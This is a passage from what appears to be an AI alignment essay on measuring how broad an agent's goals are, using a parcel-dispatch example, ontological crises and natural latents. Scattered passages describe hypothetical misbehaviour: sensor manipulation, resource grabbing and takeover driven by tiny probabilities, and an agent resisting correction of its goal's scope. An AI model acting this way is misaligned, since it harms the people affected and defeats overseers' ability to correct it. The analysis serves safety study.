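The first and third steps matter most for goal scope. Causal reach starts at the system's boundary, so a thermostat's sensor is either part of the system or the nearest part of its environment, depending on where we draw the line. For the third step, Abel and colleagues cite a result that a reward function equal to zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. Such a function ranks all states equally, so its variable count is 0, and any behaviour therefore fits a goal with no breadth.

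Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, but the four steps show only that different choices can give different answers. Some choices may still be much better than others, just as "rainy" may be a better word than "Minnesotan". For example, a frame in which a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to the predictions we can already make from gravity.

The same difficulty affects a proposal for measuring human power. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, want an AI system to preserve people's ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals, without having to know which goals they actually have. Each possible goal is a set of states. If C(g) is a person's chance of achieving goal g, with a discount for delay, that person's power in bits is:

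I = log₂ of the sum over all possible goals g of C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so reliable options count for more than unreliable ones. If a person can choose among k goals and is certain to achieve whichever they choose, their power is log₂ k.

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham warn that the list of possible goals can distort this measure, because it may divide some goals into many more variations than others. Suppose a café customer can have coffee or tea. If the list contains only those two goals, the customer has 1 bit of power and would lose all of it if either drink ran out. If the list has one entry for coffee and seven for different teas, all of them available, the customer has 3 bits. Running out of coffee would then reduce the customer's power by only 0.19 bits, while running out of tea would reduce it by all 3. An AI that used the longer list would put far more effort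 into protecting the tea, even if the customer cared equally about both drinks.

Heitzig and Potham suggest dropping the separate list and treating every state in the world model as a possible goal. Recoding then can't change the number of goals, because it doesn't change the number of states. But if the world model has seven tea states and one coffee state, the imbalance remains. They name the world model's level of detail as a possible source of faults.

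### Whose description should count

An AI system chooses its actions using its own world model, which is a good reason to measure its goal in that model's terms. If the dispatch agent's model doesn't record whether a parcel is wet, the agent will leave parcels in the rain even when a dry porch is just as close. An evaluator whose list includes dampness might assume that "parcel 1 is delivered" covers the condition of its contents, and so predict the wrong behaviour. The same concern underlies Collman's argument that distance should depend on where the system itself has to look.

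The system's design also limits which descriptions make sense. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in a 2021 post that an agent's architecture and the dynamics of its environment together determine the right decision model for it. For example, suppose the dispatch agent has three controls. One reverses the status of all three parcels, one reverses only parcel 2's status, and one reverses only parcel 3's. Each control changes just one of the recoded variables, so the strange description is the natural one for this agent. If an engineer replaced these controls with one for each parcel, the natural description would change, even if the agent still wanted the same parcels to arrive. Architecture is therefore a better guide to what an agent can do than to how broad its goal is.

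Recoding also exposes a weakness in relying entirely on the system's own variables. Suppose two suppliers each sell a dispatch agent whose goal is for parcel 2 to arrive. The first agent uses the delivery variables and the second uses the recoded ones. If the agents have the same beliefs and controls and plan perfectly, they will choose the same actions in every situation. But their variable counts are 1 and 2, so a rule that allowed only goals with a count of 1 would approve the first agent and ban the second. A supplier could also get any agent approved by encoding the agent's whole world model as a single variable.

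Real agents don't plan perfectly, and the variables they use may affect which plans they find and how they generalize to new situations. An agent that treats "parcels 1 and 2 have the same status" as a basic feature may look for matching pairs in a new depot, where it doesn't matter whether they match. These effects are a good reason to study a system's internal variables, but they don't make its present goal broader.

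An evaluator's description allows comparisons between systems, because the same list of variables applies to all of them, and it is easier to connect to the things people want to protect. However, the list may leave out the variables that matter to the system's goal. An evaluator who lists doorsteps but not the delivery log could mistake an agent whose goal is a full log for one whose goal is delivering parcels, and would notice the difference only when the agent started logging deliveries that never happened. Evaluators should also publish the list before testing systems, for the same reason that developers should fix the boundary of the task environment in advance.

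The states and their ranking should probably come from the system's world model, and the variables, boundary and units from the evaluator's. Both suppliers' agents then get a count of 1, and neither is credited with a concern that its world model can't represent. This requires translating the system's states into the evaluator's terms, which may be difficult if the two models are very different.

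Two evaluators with different lists could still disagree, so they should also check whether a comparison holds under other reasonable descriptions. G2 has a variable count of 3 under every description of the eight states that uses three yes-or-no variables, so no such description can make it narrower than G1. But which of "parcel 2 arrives" and "parcels 1 and 2 have the same status" counts as narrower can change with the description, so ranking them depends entirely on the reasons for preferring one list to the other.

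## What happens to the measures when the world model grows

A useful agent will often learn, and learning, unlike recoding, gives it new information. The dispatch agent may start with a yes or no for each of three parcels and end up with street maps, drivers' phone numbers and a list of every parcel in the country. Its goal ranked the eight states of the old model, so it needs some way to carry that ranking over to the different states of the new one. Any of the measures may then change, even if the agent wants nothing new.

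### Refinement and expansion

A world model can grow by *refinement*, which splits an old state into finer ones, or by *expansion*, which adds things the model had no place for. Economists and philosophers study both under the name of awareness growth, mainly to work out what people should believe once they think of a new possibility. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, give the example of someone deciding whether to go to the cinema. She knows the film will be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German, so she has four possibilities in mind. If she realises that the language could be easy or difficult, her model grows by refinement, because each of the four splits in two. If she realises instead that the film could be a drama, it grows by expansion, because a French drama and a German drama were not part of any of the old four.

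The best-known rule for such cases comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. If A and B are incompatible possibilities that the person already knew about, P is her old probability and P₊ is her new one, the rule is:

P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

If she thought German was twice as likely as French, she should still think so after she remembers that dramas exist. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule doesn't fully determine her new beliefs. For instance, it doesn't determine how likely a drama is. Karni and Vierø also assume that her ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts she is considering, so the outcomes she already knew about stay in the same order. But the old ranking doesn't determine where a completely new outcome belongs.

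The philosopher Richard Bradley defended a general version of the rule in 2017. Steele and Stefánsson reply that a new distinction can be evidence about old possibilities. Suppose the cinema's owner is simple-minded and our filmgoer associates simple language with thrillers. Once it occurs to her that films differ in how difficult their language is, she may reasonably raise her probability for a thriller relative to a comedy.

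Anna Mahtani objects in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes* that some cases of awareness growth are both refinement and expansion. In her example, you are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord, and you hear singing from the shower. You give the landlord and Bob a probability of 0.5 each. Bob is the only tenant you know of, so "a tenant is singing" also gets 0.5. Then you realize there might be another tenant. This splits "a tenant" into two possibilities, but it also adds a third person to the list "the landlord or Bob". Under Reverse Bayesianism, the landlord must remain exactly as likely as Bob and exactly as likely as "a tenant", which is possible only if you give the other tenant a probability of zero.

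You can't tell from the structure of a case which ratio to give up, either. In Mahtani's other example, you believe that the tails side of a ten-pence coin always shows a lion, and then discover that some coins show Stonehenge. This has the same structure as the case of the flat. But a second tenant seems to make it more likely that a tenant is singing, while the Stonehenge design shouldn't make tails more likely than heads. Bradley has accepted the objection and now thinks that one must decide which new possibility each old one corresponds to before applying the rule.

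Someone has to make the same decision for the dispatch agent's goal. In its old model, a parcel could only be in the depot or on the doorstep, so "parcel 1 is on the doorstep" and "parcel 1 is out of the depot" ranked the eight states identically. Once the agent learns about vans, a parcel can be out of the depot without being on the doorstep, so an agent with the second goal may be satisfied as soon as the van leaves.

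### Splitting the old states

Suppose the agent now tracks where each parcel is. A parcel can be in the depot, on a van, with a neighbour or on the customer's doorstep, and only the doorstep counts as delivered. Three parcels with four positions each make 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 states. G1, the goal that parcel 1 arrives, holds in 16 of the 64, because the other two parcels can be anywhere. It used to hold in 4 of 8, so its share has fallen from a half to a quarter and its bits have risen from 1 to 2. G2, the goal that all the parcels arrive, holds in 1 state of 64 instead of 1 of 8, which doubles its bits from 3 to 6. Both goals still have two outcome classes, and G3, under which more deliveries are better, still has four.

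The bits rose only because the model had learned to distinguish more ways to fail. If it had instead learned to distinguish three delivery places, such as the front step, the porch and the back door, and had kept a single category for undelivered parcels, there would still be 64 states. G1 would hold in 48 of them and G2 in 27, so G1 would fall to about 0.4 bits and G2 to about 1.2. If the model had instead learned whether each parcel was damp or dry, G1 would hold in 32 of 64 states and G2 in 8, and neither share would change. An agent's world model could grow in any of these ways while the agent still wanted the same parcels at the same addresses.

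De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, distinguishes internal from orthogonal growth. Someone who expects a novel or a book of poems as a present may realise that the poems could be in verse or prose. This growth is internal because it splits only one of the two possibilities. If she realises that any book could be a paperback or a hardback, the growth is orthogonal because it splits both. A share of the states stays the same under orthogonal growth when every old state splits into the same number of new ones.

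Weighting states by their probability protects the share if the agent's beliefs follow Karni and Vierø's rule. Suppose parcel 1 has a 90 per cent chance of arriving, so that G1 has a weighted share of 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. Under the rule, learning that the other 10 per cent is divided between the depot, the van and the neighbour doesn't change this. But the agent might reason like the filmgoer, recalling that one driver hates stairs and realising for the first time that he could be leaving parcels with neighbours on the ground floor. If it then became less confident that parcel 1 will arrive, the weighted share would change.

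The variable count is more stable. If the model records each parcel's position as one variable with four possible answers, G1 still depends on 1 variable and G2 on 3. If the model uses two yes-or-no variables per parcel, G1 depends on 2 and G2 on 6, because only one of the four combinations of answers means "delivered", so both answers matter. The increase comes from the choice of variables, so an evaluator can avoid it by counting parcels instead of variables.

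Causal steps are much more sensitive to detail. If the model learns that the dispatch order reaches the driver by phone, the old chain of two steps becomes:

dispatch order → phone → driver → van → doorstep

The doorstep is now four steps away. Refining the world model unevenly can also reverse which of two outcomes is more distant. The tidy shelf, at three steps, used to be farther away than the doorstep but is now closer, because the agent has learned more about deliveries and nothing new about shelves.

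### Adding what the model had no place for

Suppose the agent learns of 997 more parcels at other depots but still records only whether each parcel arrives. With 1,000 parcels, there are 2^1000 states, a number with 302 digits. G1 still has two classes, depends on one variable and holds in half of all states. G2 also still has two classes, but it now depends on 1,000 variables and has 1,000 bits. G3 now has 1,001 classes instead of 4, one for each possible number of arrivals from 0 to 1,000.

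The scope of G2 grows from 3 to 1,000 if G2 means "all parcels, wherever they are". If it means "all parcels at this depot", it still depends on 3 variables and has 3 bits. The two readings were equivalent in the old model, which contained only the three parcels at this depot. The agent's ranking of the eight old states therefore did not determine the scope of its goal, and saying that the scope grew from 3 to 1,000 assumes that it was 3 to begin with.

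As long as the model never has to remove anything, the old figure can be treated as a minimum, since G2 covers at least three parcels on either reading. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, mentions a system whose goal is to find a man's sister when he doesn't have one. If parcel 3 turns out to be a clerical error, the dispatch agent has only two real parcels to deliver, and G2's variable count falls.

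(Strictly, Steele and Stefánsson would classify the arrival of the 997 parcels as refinement. They speak of pure expansion only if the number of possibilities grows without any possibility becoming longer, and a complete list of deliveries does get longer when there are more parcels to list. De Canson argues that all growth is refinement, even the filmgoer's discovery of dramas, because "something else" was a possibility all along. For goal scope, it is more useful to ask whether the model has gained anything new for a goal to be about, and on that test the extra parcels are an expansion.)

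Expanding the world model can also change causal reach. If one of the new parcels is going to a customer 300 km away, the wider reading of G2 now extends 300 km from the agent. If some of the parcels belong to a rival firm, they are outside the task environment, so G2's terminal reach is no longer empty.

The table compares the measures, with G2 and G3 taken to cover parcels everywhere.

| Measure | Recoding | Refinement | Expansion |
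|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | Same | Same if the goal ignores the new detail | G1 and G2 same, G3 from 4 to 1,001 |
| Bits | Same if the number of states is finite | Can rise, fall or stay the same | G1 same, G2 and G3 from 3 to 1,000 |
| Variables | Can change, and can reverse comparisons | Same with one variable per parcel, double with two | G1 same, G2 and G3 from 3 to 1,000 |
| Regions | Can change | Can rise if the model splits a region | G1 same, G2 and G3 rise with new districts |
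| Causal steps | Can change | From 2 to 4, and can reverse comparisons | Same for the old doorsteps |
| Metres | Same | Same | G1 same, G2 and G3 rise with distant customers |
| Terminal reach | Can change | Can change if a variable straddles the boundary | G1 same, G2 and G3 can gain outside parcels |

Most changes under recoding and refinement are faults in the measures, since the agent's goal may not have changed. Changes under expansion are often correct, because a goal about 1,000 parcels is broader than a goal about three.

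### Ontological crises

So far we have stipulated what each goal means in the larger model, but an agent that replaces its own model needs a procedure for working this out. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls it an *ontological crisis* when an agent adopts a better model of the world and its goal may not be well defined in the new terms. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain nothing that corresponds exactly to an atom.

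People have similar crises. Pärnpuu describes a Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to, and who then loses her faith. She may keep helping the poor for the common good, but she has to find this new basis for the goal herself. A computer system would need some method of doing the same.

De Blanc's method applies to models with a finite number of states. The agent's action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state, and the state determines the probabilities of what the agent's sensors show. He assumes that the agent has an old model with a utility for every state and a new model with no utilities, and that both models have the same actions and sensors. He looks for a mapping φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state is the average utility of those old states, weighted by their probabilities.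 If a new state translates into an old state of utility 1 with probability 0.3 and an old state of utility 0 with probability 0.7, its utility is 0.3.

To choose φ, de Blanc also introduces a mapping in the opposite direction, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it needn't be an exact inverse. Good mappings should allow each model to stand in for the other. One can test this as follows:

1. Take a state in the new model and translate it into the old model with φ.
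2. Use the old model to predict what an action would do.
3. Translate the prediction back with φ⁻¹.
4. Compare the result with the new model's own prediction.

De Blanc also applies the same test in reverse, starting from the old model. The translated states should also lead the agent to expect the same sensor readings. He scores each mismatch by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. It is zero when the two are identical. The best pair of mappings has the smallest total mismatch. Only the structure of the models matters, so relabelling the states makes no difference.

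De Blanc tried this on an agent that can step left or right in a corridor it believes has four squares. Its sensors detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random mappings and improved them in small steps. It stopped improving at several different mappings, so he ran it ten times and kept the best one. The table shows the main entries of that mapping, with the utilities it produces for de Blanc's goal and two others.

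| New square | Old square | Right end | Third old square | As far right as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 1.495 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

De Blanc's own goal changes little. The agent should still stand at the right end, the goal still has two classes, and its share falls from 1 in 4 to 1 in 5 only because the corridor is longer. But the yes-or-no goal of standing on the third old square goes from two classes to three, because the middle square is now worth about half as much as the fourth. The goal of standing as far right as possible goes from four classes to five. The procedure therefore doesn't preserve the class count in general. A mapping that sent each new state to exactly one old state could not add classes, because every new utility would be a copy of an old one. The values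 are also rounded, and since the class count treats any difference as a new class, a tiny error in the mapping could create more of them.

The procedure has a more serious limitation when a goal has two readings. A new state's utility depends only on φ and the utilities of the old states. Both readings of G2 gave the old states the same utilities, so the procedure must translate both readings the same way. If φ matches states by their first three parcels and ignores the rest, both readings become "the three original parcels arrive". This would be right for an agent that cared only about its own depot and wrong for one that cared about all parcels. No criterion based only on the structure of the two models could do better, because that structure doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two readings apart.

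De Blanc calls his method a first attempt, ad hoc and too slow for large models. Moving from 3 parcels to 1,000, for example, would require a matrix for φ with 8 rows and 2^1000 columns. He also considers avoiding the problem by giving the agent a goal about its own sensor readings, since the set of possible readings stays the same when the rest of the model changes. He rejects this because the readings are only a proxy for what the builders want, and the agent may manipulate them. The scope of such a goal would still be almost completely stable. An agent whose only goal is for its temperature sensor to read 23 would keep that goal after learning quantum physics, so stability under growth doesn't show that a goal is safe.

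### When the translation fails

Stuart Armstrong, whose low-impact penalty gave an AI billions of variables to preserve, has considered what could happen if a method like de Blanc's fails. He thinks an AI is very unlikely to stop understanding the world altogether, since its own discoveries probably caused the crisis. The change in its world model could scramble its utility function so badly that the AI can't influence it, which he rates as a low danger. If the AI can still influence the scrambled function, he rates the danger as very high, although the resulting goal might be so bizarre that people would notice. He thinks the most dangerous result is the old function with a lot of noise added, because the AI would be hard to tell apart from one that still had its old goal.

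Armstrong's ranking doesn't follow the scope of the goal. One scrambled function he describes gives very different values to states that differ only in microscopic detail. Such a goal could depend on the position of every molecule in the depot and so have an enormous variable count, but he expects the AI to do nothing because it can't control the molecules. A little noise in G1, by contrast, might leave the count at 1 but replace the customer's doorstep with the one next door.

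Several readers doubted that an AI with little influence over its utility would be inactive. It might gather resources to look for some influence, or act on tiny differences in probability. One reader imagined an AI that only wants to move a speck of dust by a micrometre on a distant planet that meets some very unlikely condition. The AI would still have reason to take over the universe in case such a planet exists. This seems right for an AI that pursues small probabilities without limit, though its goal still concerns only one speck.

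Another reader questioned whether an AI would have a crisis at all. If its beliefs and goal are written in the same ontology, it can't simply abandon that ontology. It will either grow more confused or represent the new physics in the old terms, and either way its utility function will still apply. The problem remains, because the function may no longer match reality as its designers intended. This suggests that an agent could keep every measure of its goal's scope constant while the goal gradually stops referring to the things it was supposed to be about.

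A goal is more likely to survive growth in the world model when it uses everyday concepts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, treat ontological crises as part of a wider problem for any agent smaller than the world it lives in. Such an agent can't model everything in detail, so it needs models at several levels, from atoms up to tables and chairs, and these don't match perfectly. Everything people value seems to belong to the higher levels. This is why people could learn that tables are mostly empty space and still want tables. Similarly, G1 would survive the discovery that parcels are made of quarks, because the goal is about parcels and quarks belong to a much lower level.

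Demski and Garrabrant leave open what happens to values when the high-level model changes radically. The 997 extra parcels are a small change of that kind. They change which parcels there are to deliver, though not what a parcel is made of, so we have to decide how a goal about parcels applies to the extra ones.

### Goals that stretch with their concepts

Richard Ngo suggested in 2020 how a trained agent might take a position without explicit translation. He thinks it is unhelpful to describe an agent's goal as a utility function over states of the world, because almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. In his account, an agent's goals are instead formulated in its own concepts, which may concern outcomes, rules or its own thoughts. If a concept adjusts to new circumstances, any goal that uses it adjusts too.

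On this account, an agent trained in a simulation may transfer its attitudes from simulated objects to their real counterparts, in a much larger world. If training always rewarded it for collecting resources, it may want as many as possible, with no upper limit. Agents that learned to compete in a small arena may keep competing at a much larger scale. Ngo's main evidence is that human goals have likewise extended beyond the setting they evolved in. He also expects developers to encourage this kind of generalization, since someone who wants an AI to run a company will want it to think about consequences years ahead.

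For the dispatch agent, Ngo's account and de Blanc's procedure can give opposite results. If the agent learned the concept "parcel" and wants all parcels delivered, its goal covers the 997 new ones as soon as it learns of them. De Blanc's procedure would leave them out if its mapping matched states by the original three parcels. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because de Blanc proposes what an agent should do, while Ngo predicts what trained agents will do. But Ngo's outcome is more likely if nobody intervenes, because it doesn't require adding anything to the agent.

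A goal's scope depends on which concept the agent learned. "Parcels on my list" would cover only three parcels in the same situation, and training on three parcels may not favour that concept over a broader one. A concept can also come to include new kinds of thing. An agent that starts to treat letters, pallets or emailed documents as parcels will have far more to deliver, even if its model contains no new objects. It is then harder to tell whether the goal has changed or always included letters. Ngo concedes that predicting how an advanced agent's concepts will generalize looks intractably difficult. The analogy with humans doesn't make it much easier, because people's concern for strangers has grown but most people still care far more about their own families.

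### The measure, the goal and the behaviour

A measure can change after an agent learns something even if the agent's goal and behaviour stay the same. G1 rose from 1 bit to 2 when the model grew to include four positions for each parcel, but the agent could have kept sending the same van to the same address. Such a change has no bearing on safety. An evaluator can remove it by using the larger model to measure the goal as it was before and after the growth, and comparing only those two figures.

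An agent's behaviour can also change while its goal and the goal's measures stay the same. When an agent with G1 learns of 997 other parcels, it also learns of the vans that carry them. If it had already reserved every van in its own depot for parcel 1, it may now take vans from other depots too and leave hundreds of customers waiting, although G1 still depends on one variable. This can happen even when growth adds no new objects. The working-paper version of Karni and Vierø's article treats the discovery of new links between acts and consequences as a separate case, in which events that the decision maker had ruled out become possible. If the dispatch agent finds out that phoning a driver makes him skip his other stops, its goal covers no more of the world than before, but the agent has a new way to disrupt other deliveries.

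The goal can also change while the measures stay the same. Suppose a bad translation replaces "parcel 1 is on the doorstep" with "parcel 1 is in the depot". The new goal also has two classes, depends on one variable and holds in 16 of 64 states. A developer who monitored only these figures would not notice the change, even though the customer would never get the parcel.

Behaviour matters most because it causes harm, and the content of the goal matters because it determines how the agent will behave once it learns of more parcels. Watching the agent deliver three parcels can't show whether it would also work for the other 997, because both readings of G2 lead to the same actions until the agent learns that those parcels exist. A change in a measure is worrying when it means the agent now has reason to act for the sake of more things, as it does if G2 comes to cover every parcel in the country.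 A developer who wants the agent to care only about its own depot has good reason to settle the goal's scope before the agent learns about the other depots. After that, an agent that wants all 1,000 parcels delivered would have a reason to resist any correction that excluded 997 of them.

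## Attempts to free the measure from the system's own ontology

The dispatch agent's goals gained or lost bits when the agent merely learned where parcels spend the afternoon. To compare the agent before and after it learned this, or to compare it with a different agent, an evaluator needs a measure that doesn't depend on how either agent describes the world. The evaluator could use physical units or a fixed list of variables, or replace counts with probabilities. A more theoretical proposal is to look for variables that any good model would share. The evaluator could also give up counting and ask how much extra resources would help achieve a goal.

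### Physical units and a fixed model

Metres and seconds don't depend on the agent's vocabulary. If G1 concerns a doorstep 4 km from the depot until six o'clock this evening, it still does after the agent learns about vans, phones and quarks. The same units also work for a thermostat or a trading program, so an evaluator can compare very different systems. Energy is less useful because it measures the effort a goal requires better than it measures the goal's scope. For example, warming a 500-cubic-metre swimming pool by one degree takes about 580 kilowatt-hours, far more than sending the message that ends a war.

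An evaluator can only measure the distance to something after finding out what it is. A parcel has an address, but a customer's trust in the firm doesn't, and neither do many of the things an agent might represent in its own way. A fixed list of variables has the same problem, because someone has to work out which items, if any, match the variables in the agent's model.

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), John Wentworth, who commented on Shimi's post, explains why this is hard. He considers an AI that tries to help a person and has to translate the person's values into its own world model. An evaluator who translates an AI's goal faces the same difficulty in reverse.

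Wentworth starts from the fact that values mostly concern *latent variables*, which a model infers rather than observes directly. People care about trees and other people, not the light that reaches their eyes. They also care about the actual state of these things. Someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out whether he is. Yet the inputs to people's values are parts of their world models, and some of those parts may not correspond to anything real. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, and not just their own belief that the ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, the AI has no happiness to improve, and an evaluator has no distance in metres to measure.

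An AI that uses a person's model of the world may make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, the variables that the person's values depend on may be undefined.

Asking the agent to rank examples doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country, but the person doesn't notice it unless the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that the person objects only to genocides that appear in the news. Similarly, an evaluator might show the dispatch agent pairs of delivery records and ask which it prefers. If the agent cares about dampness but the records don't mention it, its answers will make its goal look narrower than it is.

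An evaluator who watches what the agent does, or even what it calculates, can also miss part of its goal. The agent's choices don't show how it values things they can't affect. In a later comment on the post, Wentworth points out that an agent can care about far more than it ever thinks about. Programmers can define an infinite list with a short rule and calculate an item only when they need it, and he thinks people's world models work in a similar way. Suppose an agent's utility is a sum with one term for each parcel in the country. To make a decision that affects only parcel 3, it has to calculate only that parcel's term. An evaluator who recorded which variables the agent used for that decision would give the goal a variable count of 1 instead of several million.

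A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem*, who notes how similar it is to de Blanc's ontological crises, suggests building the fixed model into the agent. The agent has a coarse model that never changes, and its reward function r ranks only the states of that model. Each more detailed model that it might come to believe must include a map ι from its own states to the coarse ones. The value of a detailed state s is then:

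r(ι(s))

The coarse model gives a range of probabilities for each action's effects, instead of exact figures, so that many different worlds can fit it. For the dispatch agent, the coarse model could be the original eight states. When the agent learns that a parcel can be in four positions, each of the 64 new states maps to one of the eight, and counts made in the coarse model stay the same. This agent only considers models that already include a translation, so unlike de Blanc's agent, it never has to search for one after a crisis.

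However, it also can't adopt a model that lacks such a map, no matter how well that model predicts. The coarse model's designer also has to decide in advance whether the model has room for more parcels. If it contains only three, G2 will concern three parcels even if the agent discovers more. A developer may want this, but the goal's scope is stable only because the developer has stipulated it.

### Probabilities in place of counts

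G1's share fell when the world model split "not delivered" into three possibilities. Probabilities don't have this fault. An evaluator can choose a baseline, meaning a fixed probability for every outcome, and define a goal's bits as:

bits = −log₂ (baseline probability that the goal is met)

Splitting a state doesn't change the result, because it only divides the state's probability among the new states. Recoding doesn't change the result either. The baseline belongs to the evaluator, so it stays the same when the agent revises its estimate of how reliable the drivers are.

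But the result now depends on the baseline. The table shows the bits for three goals under three baselines. In each baseline, every parcel has the same chance of arriving, independently of the others.

| Chance that each parcel arrives | Parcel 2 arrives | Parcels 1 and 2 have the same status | All three arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 3.3 | 0.3 | 10.0 |
| 50 per cent | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 90 per cent | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

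Under any baseline, "all three arrive" has at least as many bits as "parcel 2 arrives", because parcel 2 arrives in every state where all three do. But neither of the first two goals includes the other, and their order reverses between the 10 per cent row and the 90 per cent row.

Giving all possibilities equal probability requires a list of possibilities, and the result depends on which list is used. In the earlier example of the van's 60 km trip, a list of times and a list of speeds gave different answers. Continuous quantities cause another problem. If a thermostat's goal is for the room to be at exactly 23 °C, any smooth baseline gives that temperature a probability of zero, so the goal has infinitely many bits until someone adds a margin of error.

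Another candidate is to give more probability to outcomes that a short program could produce, which seems to avoid any particular vocabulary. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter used this kind of weighting to define machine intelligence as average performance across a huge range of environments. But the length of the shortest program depends on which *universal Turing machine* (an idealized computer that can run any program) runs it. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that Legg and Hutter's measure is unbiased only if one restricts the choice of machine. A measure of goal scope with the same kind of baseline would depend on the same choice.

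Researchers who study power-seeking have had a similar problem. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner treats an agent's reward function as randomly drawn and studies how likely each action is to be optimal. He proves that changing the distribution of rewards can change which action is most likely to be optimal, even in the same environment. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also draws an agent's desires at random. He thinks there is a very natural way to assign probabilities to desires, but he knows of none for the decisions the agent might face, so some of his results depend on which decision one assumes it faces.

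A more basic limitation is that these bits, like the share they replace, measure how demanding a goal is rather than how broad it is. Probabilities would be more useful if they could improve the variable count. One way to try is to credit each parcel with the baseline probability that changing its status would change whether the goal is met, and add up the credits. G1 gets 1 under every baseline, because parcel 1 always matters and the others never do. Under G2, each parcel matters only when the other two have arrived. If each parcel has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, G2 gets 0.25 per parcel and 0.75 in total. If the chance is 90 per cent, it gets 0.81 per parcel and 2.43 in total. G2, which concerns three parcels, is therefore narrower than G1, which concerns one, under the first baseline and broader under the second. The plain variable count ranks G2 as broader under both.

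### Natural latents

*The Pointers Problem* also gives a reason for optimism. The concept of a tree corresponds to a pattern that recurs in many places, so you can learn something about other trees by examining one. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a radically different world model could recognize this pattern. If different good models do share some variables, we could count those and ignore the rest.

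Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the information in one of its own variables. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with latent variables of its own. Alice's latent variable is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

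- *Mediation*: for anyone who knows the latent, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂.

Suppose X₁ is a photograph of the customer's doorstep and X₂ is a text message from the customer. Alice's latent is whether parcel 1 has arrived. She can learn this from either observation, so the redundancy condition holds. If she already knows that the parcel has arrived, she can learn nothing about the wording of the message from the lighting in the photograph, so the mediation condition also holds.

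Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is then a function of any latent of Bob's that also meets the mediation condition. Bob's latent has to contain any information that the two observations share, since otherwise one observation would still give information about the other to someone who knew the latent. The observations share the fact that the parcel has arrived, so Bob's latent must include that fact. Bob might, for instance, distinguish between "van A delivered it", "van B delivered it" and "not delivered". Anyone who knows which of these is true can work out whether the parcel has arrived. But knowing that it has arrived isn't enough to work out which van delivered it, so Alice's model may not be able to express a goal about van A.

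No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use either the photograph or the message as his latent, because each trivially meets the mediation condition. The guarantee therefore requires that Alice can work out her latent from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real variables rarely meet the theorem's conditions exactly, but the theorem allows for small errors. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes the median result, then does the same again. The two medians nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen one batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the other. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits.

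Temperature in a gas is the standard example of a natural latent. Two well-separated pockets of gas in the same container give almost the same estimate of the temperature, and apart from that shared temperature their molecules are nearly independent. This may help de Blanc's agent, which has a goal about temperature and switches to quantum physics. If the new theory makes the same predictions about two pockets of gas and fully explains the connection between them, its variables must determine the temperature, so the goal would still make sense. The theorem doesn't show the agent how to find the translation, though. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, and that this is hard.

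The theorem's assumptions limit its use for defining goal scope. The agents must agree on the probabilities of the observations, and each agent's latents must explain the whole connection between those observations. Many pairs of observations also have no natural latent with any content. An exact one exists only if both observations reveal the same fact with certainty and are independent once that fact is known.

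The variable count depends most on the assumption that Alice and Bob divide their observations into X₁ and X₂ in the same way. With the photograph and the message for parcel 2, "parcel 2 has arrived" is a natural latent. "Parcels 1 and 2 have the same status" isn't, because a photograph of one doorstep doesn't show what has happened at the other. This supports the ordinary description of the depot over the recoded one. But if X₁ is the depot's complete inventory and X₂ is the complete delivery log, each reveals the status of all three parcels, and the natural latent is all three statuses together. The theorem guarantees that both agents have this information, but it doesn't determine how to divide it into variables. The delivery variables, the recoded variables and a single variable with eight values all express it perfectly. To get a count, an evaluator therefore has to choose how to divide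 the evidence, and dividing it by place already assumes that places are the right units.

The theorem also doesn't determine which natural latents a goal is about. Even if the statuses of the 997 parcels at other depots are all natural latents, G2 may or may not cover them.

A goal also does not have to concern natural latents. Wentworth has described paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque on a spacecraft that is about to leave the solar system. It makes sense to want your name on board, but if someone secretly removed the plaque at the last minute, you might never find out. After the launch, there may be no record on Earth of whether your name is on the spacecraft, so the redundancy condition fails.

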